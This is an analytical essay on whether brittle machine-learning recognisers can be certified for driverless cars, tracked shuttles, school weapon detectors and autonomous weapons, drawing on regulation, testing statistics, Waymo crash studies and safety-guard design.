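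Sidley found no quantitative performance requirement for meeting this standard in the draft it reviewed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass-or-fail criteria. This lets authorities consider evidence that no fixed test would cover, but two authorities could disagree about whether the same test of 3,000 signs is enough. Regulators are trying to limit such disagreements with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which includes worked examples and advice on judging simulations.

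An earlier EU regulation on automated driving, 2022/1426, gave an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation and allowed manufacturers to justify a different measure.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about attacks. Providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the article names. The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

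These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 15 will not apply directly to most of the systems whose errors are most dangerous. Cars and aircraft have separate approval laws, which EU lawmakers must update to take account of the Act's requirements. The Act excludes military systems. A school gun detector does not clearly fit the list of high-risk uses, because the education entries cover matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in exams.

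For weapons, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy required realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The trial in which Marines hid under a cardboard box was a test of this kind. The directive set no minimum accuracy, and the U.S. military's system safety standard warns that the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best.

### How much testing would prove a rate?

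Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a failure happens in fewer than a share r of trials. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence, the manufacturer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / r for small r

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The same rule works for miles or hours:

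| Rate to rule out | Testing needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| One missed stop sign in 1,000 | 3,000 signs |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a US road-death rate | 275 million miles |
| One death per 10 million hours, the EU's indicative figure | 30 million hours |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND published the calculation for American roads in 2016. The distance required seemed far out of reach then, but Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. If nobody had died in 200 million miles, that would show a death rate below 1.5 per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the distance needed to show that the cars match the human rate from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

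It takes much longer to show that a car is somewhat better than human drivers. If it caused 20 percent fewer deaths, engineers would need roughly 5 billion miles of driving to show it, over which they would expect about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. Injuries are more frequent, so engineers need fewer miles to compare injury rates. At the rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the car's rate is no higher than that of human drivers. But a car with fewer minor crashes than human drivers could still have more fatal ones.

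No practical road test could show that a system meets the target of one failure per billion hours. Even if all 3,871 driving systems in Waymo's June recall ran day and night, they would need 88 years without a failure to show it.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three thousand frames of one sign are closer to one trial than to 3,000. A software update changes the system, so engineers can count the earlier miles only if they can argue that the update made nothing worse. Ordinary driving provides little evidence about how the system handles deliberate attacks.

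People get a driving licence after a short test. Lohn considers licensing AI in the same way, as an operator, and finds the idea promising but not yet practical. Cars with the same software may all have the same blind spots, which human drivers do not. An examiner can also assume that a person who reads a clean stop sign can read one with tape on it, but cannot safely assume this of an object recognition system.

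### Is 97 percent accuracy far from one error in a billion?

The National Academies report that the best computer vision algorithm is 97.0 percent accurate on ImageNet, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap, so engineers must design systems that tolerate the recogniser's errors.

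The 97.0 percent that the Academies cite from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) is generous, because it counts a picture as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The first guess of the largest network, which achieved that score, was right for 84.3 percent of the pictures. A car that had to act on the first guess would have an error rate of 15.7 percent, about five times the 3 percent that the Academies' figure implies. The network was also no longer the best by 2025, since CoCa had reached 91.0 percent with its first guess in 2022. The Academies also report that ImageNet errors fell from 26 to under 3 percent. Those figures probably use the five-guess score as well, because the ImageNet competition ranked its entries that way.

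A larger problem is that the two figures have different units. The 97.0 percent is the share of pictures classified correctly. The Academies give no unit for one in a billion, but in aviation the figure refers to hours of flight. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 3 percent would mean 3,240 wrong answers an hour. Most would do no harm, since they might last for a single frame or concern something far from the road. ImageNet also contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and confusing two of them counts as an error even though a car should brake for either.

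To get from recognition errors to accidents, engineers need something like

failures per hour = occasions per hour × chance of missing the object throughout × chance that the miss causes harm

If a car passes 20 stop signs an hour, fails to detect one in 10,000 during the whole approach, and crashes after one miss in 100, it will crash at a stop sign about once in 50,000 hours. An ImageNet score doesn't provide any of these three numbers. The Academies' comparison is still a fair warning that image classifiers make far more errors than safety engineers usually accept, but "30 million times too many" is not a meaningful measure of the difference.

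### Lohn's argument about familiar data

Lohn made a similar comparison in 2020, with explicit units. A recogniser that handles ten pictures a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail only once in 1,000 hours, the loosest target rate on Lohn's aviation scale, it would need to be 99.999997% accurate. The loosest automotive rate is a thousand times stricter. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time had accuracies in the upper 80s of percent with one guess per picture and in the upper 90s with five.

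Those scores came from test pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. Lohn therefore argues that reliability is a problem even before a recogniser is given anything unfamiliar. That conclusion is sound for a classifier working alone, but the calculation treats every misclassified picture as a system failure. Lohn acknowledges that safety levels apply to whole functions, and that two less reliable components can together meet a stricter level if they fail independently.

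The paper also argues that neural networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests. Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out areas, at ten strengths each, and tested five networks on them. In many cases accuracy fell gradually, though in some it dropped suddenly. All five networks were less accurate on pictures with many small blocked areas, which resemble falling snow, than on pictures with one large blocked area of about the same total size.

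Average accuracy can fall gradually even if the system fails abruptly on individual pictures. If it suddenly began to misidentify each of the 1,000 pictures at a different strength of blur, the average would still decline smoothly. Lohn also did not test people on these pictures. On deliberate attacks, the paper points out that draining a car's brake fluid is easy and nobody calls cars brittle because of it. But a saboteur has to reach each car separately to do that, whereas tape on one sign can mislead many cars.

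Lohn suggests setting separate acceptable failure rates for familiar, somewhat unfamiliar and very unfamiliar conditions, and estimating how often each occurs. Suppose a detector misses one sign in 10,000 in ordinary weather and one in 100 in snow, and 2 percent of the signs it encounters are in snow. It would miss about one sign in 3,400 overall, and two thirds of the misses would occur in snow. A random test of 3,000 signs would include only about 60 in snow, and the detector would have a 55 percent chance of getting all 60 right. To find the weakness reliably, engineers would have to test about 300 signs in snow.

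## Does brittleness rule out certification?

Road tests cannot show that a car fails less than once in a billion hours, and no proof covers every way a stop sign can appear to a camera. These limits support an argument that nobody can properly certify a system that needs a recogniser to act around people:

1. An authority should approve such a system only if it has good grounds for an upper limit on how often the system will fail dangerously.
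2. Testing alone cannot establish a very low limit.
3. Nobody understands a trained recogniser well enough to establish the limit by analysing how it works.
4. People can provoke failures on purpose, so a failure rate measured without attackers may not hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, defend the first three premises but do not conclude that certification is impossible. They also explain why the argument does not apply to aircraft software. If a system has run for n hours without failing and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50 percent. Aircraft engineers know more, because they have checked the design and the code against written requirements. If that work makes them 95 percent confident that the software contains no faults, then after n hours without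 a failure, another 10n are likely. To be confident about the 100,000 hours that a new fleet might fly in its first year, they need only 10,000 hours of testing without a failure. Each year of flying without a failure then adds evidence that the next will be safe.

Engineers cannot gain early confidence in a recogniser by checking its design, because its weights come from training. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, objects to expanding a fleet based only on tests and good experience.

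Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, comes closest to concluding that brittleness rules out certification. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she wrote that computer vision based on machine learning could not identify moving targets better than people, and would not in the near future. But she thought it "far too premature" to assume this would always be true. She wanted strict certification instead of a ban. Manufacturers and armed forces would have to prove in rigorous tests that a weapon did better than people in similar circumstances and had safeguards against cyberattacks. She argued that armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

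In 2021 Cummings applied similar reasoning to cars and medicine, and concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. She placed driverless cars at level 6 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that a prototype has worked in relevant conditions but not yet in realistic ones. New kinds of lidar kept appearing, and each required engineers to retrain the software that combined the sensors' data. But she warned that demanding perfection could deprive society of the benefits, and she thought slow driverless shuttles could have a role in protected surroundings.

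Some of her evidence is now out of date. In 2019 she pointed to a network that failed to recognize a school bus lying on its side. Newer models handle such images much better, and Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver. But her demand for proof before use does not depend on those examples.

The argument has two gaps. Its premise about analysis concerns a single component, but authorities approve a whole system for a stated use. The argument also leaves open how low the limit has to be.

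### Certify the system, not the recogniser

Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to trust the recogniser as little as possible and to let simpler guards overrule it. If a guard needs no machine learning, engineers can certify it by conventional methods. Suppose a neural network steers a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, or geofence. Even if the network misreads everything in front of the camera, these systems can keep the drone inside. Similarly, a shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated recognition to avoid other traffic.

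In city traffic, a guard needs the positions of other road users, and it usually gets them from a recogniser. If the recogniser misses a pedestrian, she is missing from the model of the surroundings that the guard uses, and the guard will approve a path that runs into her. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system unassuredly guarded, even if engineers have verified every line of the guard's code.

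A simple formula shows why this matters:

dangerous failures per hour = r × [(1 − c) + c × m]

Here r is how often the main system makes a dangerous decision, c is the share of those decisions that the guard can detect, and m is the chance that the guard fails to stop a decision it can detect. Suppose r is one in 1,000 hours and m is one in 10,000. If the guard can detect every kind of dangerous decision, as a geofence might, there is one failure in 10 million hours. If it can detect only 60 percent of them, there is one in 2,500 hours, and making the guard perfectly reliable would hardly change that rate.

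Emergency braking is a partial solution, because a conventional program can brake when radar detects a solid object ahead, without identifying the object. But forward collisions make up only some of the 37 categories in an American study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite tests in which current automatic braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. And braking does not help when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, a kind of interference that San Francisco has reported.

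An emergency backup that brakes hard too often is also dangerous. Nuclear power stations address a similar problem with a layer between normal control and emergency shutdown, which keeps the reactor within safe limits so that the shutdown system rarely has to act. In a car, the main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency backup would brake hard for any obstruction. A middle layer could change lanes early in case the main system has misidentified the object. This layer may use machine learning, because its task is to make emergency braking rare. The strict guarantee still covers only the hazards that the simple backup can detect and stop.

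### Narrow the conditions of use

A smaller operational design domain makes a system easier to test and guard. A shuttle limited to 20 kilometres an hour can brake gently to a stop in about 5 metres, instead of the 32 metres it would need at 50, so it can react to objects much later. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the domain further and giving each part its own backup. In dense traffic, the backup could be radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could be a camera program that uses no machine learning, detects objects further ahead and reduces speed.

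The car must then recognise which conditions it is in. This may be easy for a motorway but hard for fog, which takes the car outside its domain and also impairs the cameras that should detect it. Tesla's system failed to detect such conditions in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, and Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a motorway ramp. The National Academies want recognisers that can detect when an input is unlike their training data, but warn that nobody can check all the assumptions behind such a detector before it is used.

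Strange events also happen in good weather on mapped streets. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian for several metres after a human driver hit her and threw her under it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this. They add that new difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as engineers collect more of them, so a company cannot assume that its list is nearly complete.

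Restricting operation to good weather or low speeds does not stop an attacker from putting tape on a sign. Fencing the route offers more protection because it limits who can reach the objects the system has to recognise.

### Compare it with people

Human drivers have no proven limit on their failures either. If a robotaxi causes less harm than the drivers it replaces, refusing to approve it could lead to more deaths.

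Waymo's record is the best evidence for this reply. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage data, matched to the places, road types and vehicle types in Waymo's service. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. At junctions, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91 percent lower (76 to 98). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

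In newer figures covering more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts, a reduction of 82 percent. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found a reduction of 80 percent, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown.

For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a rate of 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. That is about three crashes, when human drivers would be expected to have 57 over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Deaths are rarer still, so we can conclude little about them from these figures.

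*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even minor driverless crashes, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The institute therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Their crash rate was 68 percent below the human rate. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

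This method depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain San Francisco's result. Streetsblog also considers the average human driver too low a standard. Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern safety features. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains little of the gap.

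All these results are for one company, Waymo, whose cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Crash rates are also an indirect measure of recognition, because crashes can have other causes. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes up to mid-2025, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel fell off.

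Even a large safety advantage over human drivers may not satisfy the public. Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, said that cutting road deaths to a tenth would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby infer that driverless cars might have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which no fleet could demonstrate by driving. But Diess was predicting how people would react, and their reaction would not make 320 deaths worse than 3,200.

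People also make fatal recognition errors, so a certifier who compares a machine with an ideal human observer will set the wrong standard. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. They shot both down and killed all 26 people on board. Someone on the radar aircraft directing the fighters had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

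### Why a good record does not cover attacks

A fleet's record measures how often it fails under the conditions it has met. For a car reading signs, the overall rate is

misses per sign = (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁

where q is the share of signs that somebody has altered to fool the car, r₀ is the miss rate for ordinary signs and r₁ is the miss rate for altered ones. As long as q is close to zero, even 270 million miles provide almost no information about r₁.

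Suppose people miss one sign in 200,000, with or without tape on it, and the car misses one ordinary sign in a million, making it five times better. If attackers then alter one sign in 100,000 and the car misses half of those, its overall rate rises to about one in 167,000, slightly worse than the human rate. Nobody could have predicted this from the car's earlier record, and the share of altered signs could rise quickly if somebody published a pattern that worked on every car in the fleet.

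An authority therefore needs separate evidence about attacks. It can hire testers to search for patterns that fool the cars, require limits on the harm a wrong reading can do, and check how quickly the company can repair its cars. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if some of the fixes are imperfect. But an attacker can look for a new weakness after each fix.

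### A vehicle on a separate track

A driverless vehicle on an isolated track can have a conventional guard for its speed, its position and its distance from the next vehicle. Driverless metro trains have worked without object recognition for decades. Railway engineers are familiar with the remaining dangers, such as someone climbing over the fence, and can measure how well barriers and alarms deal with them.

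Brittleness does not rule out certification here, provided the recogniser can trigger extra stops but cannot cancel any. If it misses an object, the vehicle is as safe as it would be without the recogniser. Engineers would still have to limit false alarms, because hard braking can injure standing passengers.

The separation matters more than the low speed. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry driver slowly backed towards a driverless shuttle and expected it to move back too. The shuttle could not drive in reverse, and the two collided.

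### A city robotaxi

A robotaxi has no guard that covers every important hazard without machine learning, so nobody can derive a strict limit on its failure rate from its design. But a large fleet can drive enough to establish a moderate limit. If Waymo's cars average 20 miles an hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is a rate of one per 4.5 million hours, and after allowing for chance, the true rate is still probably below one per million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby would call that modest assurance, well short of the one per billion hours they associate with aircraft. The estimate includes crashes that other drivers caused, but it assumes that today's software is at least as safe as older versions.

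This is enough for approval if the standard is to do less harm than human drivers in the same cities under ordinary conditions. It does not justify approving another company's cars, which need their own record. While a new company collects its first miles, other road users face a risk that nobody can state precisely. Trained safety drivers can reduce that risk, but Uber's crash in Tempe showed that somebody has to check that they are watching the road.

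An approval should also require companies to report their mileage, because IIHS found the current data too poor to monitor a rapid expansion. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking smaller claims, for example that the car always stays a metre away from pedestrians. If violations become more frequent, engineers may find the cause before anyone gets hurt. Resistance to deliberate attacks remains the weakest part of the case.

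### A school weapon detector

If a detector misses a gun, the school is usually no worse off than without one, unless staff have relied on it and dropped other precautions. But a false alert can bring armed police to an innocent pupil. The approval should therefore cover everything that happens between the alert and the arrival of the police, including whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

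Testing is more practical here than for a billion-hour target. A school district could run the detector for a year without passing its alerts to the police, and count how many would have led to an armed response. By the rule of three described earlier, 3,000 alerts without a wrongful response would show that fewer than one alert in 1,000 leads to a wrongful response. Baltimore County has received thousands of alerts since 2023, so a large district could collect this evidence in a few years. Staff could measure how often the detector misses guns by carrying replicas past the cameras when the building is empty.

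A brittle detector can still be approved, but its accuracy score alone should not be enough. A comparison with people would also have to include what else a school could spend the same money on, such as another trained adult at the door, because a detector could pass every test of false alerts and still not be worth having.

### A weapon that selects its own targets

Whether a weapon needs a recogniser depends largely on its target. Cummings points to the Tomahawk missile, which can hit a fixed, mapped target from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a metre. It matches the landscape to a stored map and does not use machine learning. This avoids the brittleness of a trained recogniser, but the people who choose the target can still make mistakes. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the CIA had supplied the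 wrong coordinates. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away.

Moving targets are much harder. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller makes the strongest case for allowing machines to select them, arguing that machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. Critics object that a machine cannot understand people's intentions, but Heller replies that the law mostly depends on visible facts. A uniform makes a soldier a lawful target, and raised hands or a white flag mean surrender, whatever the person is thinking. If he is right, much of the task is object recognition.

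Heller also stresses how badly people perform in combat. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A machine feels no fear or anger, and because it has no instinct to protect itself, it could wait for more information before firing. Heller prefers Cummings's certification to human control in battle, because the people who program and test a weapon have time to think.

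His evidence about recognition is weaker. He cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer products with 94.78 percent accuracy, about as well as people, and a security product that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. Nobody was disguising the consumer products to fool the camera. As with school detectors, a high score for recognising guns does not measure how often a system mistakes a harmless object for one. On a street with 1,000 civilians and five fighters, a system that is right 95 percent of the time about both groups would mark about 50 civilians as targets.

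Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, object that an enemy can provoke errors no soldier would make, so a weapon that did better than soldiers on average could still attack a school bus. They call for a human operator as a fail-safe and a cautious approach to regulation while the weaknesses remain poorly understood.

The main difficulty for Heller's position is that an enemy can design a new deception after a weapon has been certified. The weapon could pass a fair test and fail a week later against a pattern that did not exist during testing.

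Adversarial manipulation also weakens the operator's control. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it correctly, but its automatic explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky. An attacker could use the same method to make a wrong target look well justified. An operator who can study the original picture may still notice the school bus, but one who sees only the label and explanation has little basis for overruling the machine.

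Time pressure further weakens human supervision. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery whose operator had less than ten seconds to react shot down a British Tornado jet. The army then kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. In a second accident, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, which automatically started an attack on a friendly aircraft. The American policy group ARI, which described both cases in April 2026, concludes that supervisors often end up approving whatever the machine proposes.

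ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. It cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to begin to understand a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies behind the proposal tested drivers in a laboratory. Five seconds is also only half the time that proved too short for the Patriot operator. The rule would prevent instant approval but would not ensure a good decision. ARI also proposes that suppliers show how robust a system is and document its known failures before they receive a contract.

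The argument from brittleness is stronger for weapons than for the other three uses. A guard can keep the weapon inside a defined area, but it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer there without a recogniser. Opponents will try to deceive the weapon from the first day, so its record in peacetime exercises is a poor guide to how it will perform in war. Cummings's standard would require the weapon to identify people better than soldiers do while a skilled team tries to fool both. No army has published the result of such a test. A weapon that passed would also need repeated testing during a war, because an enemy who captured one could search it for weaknesses.
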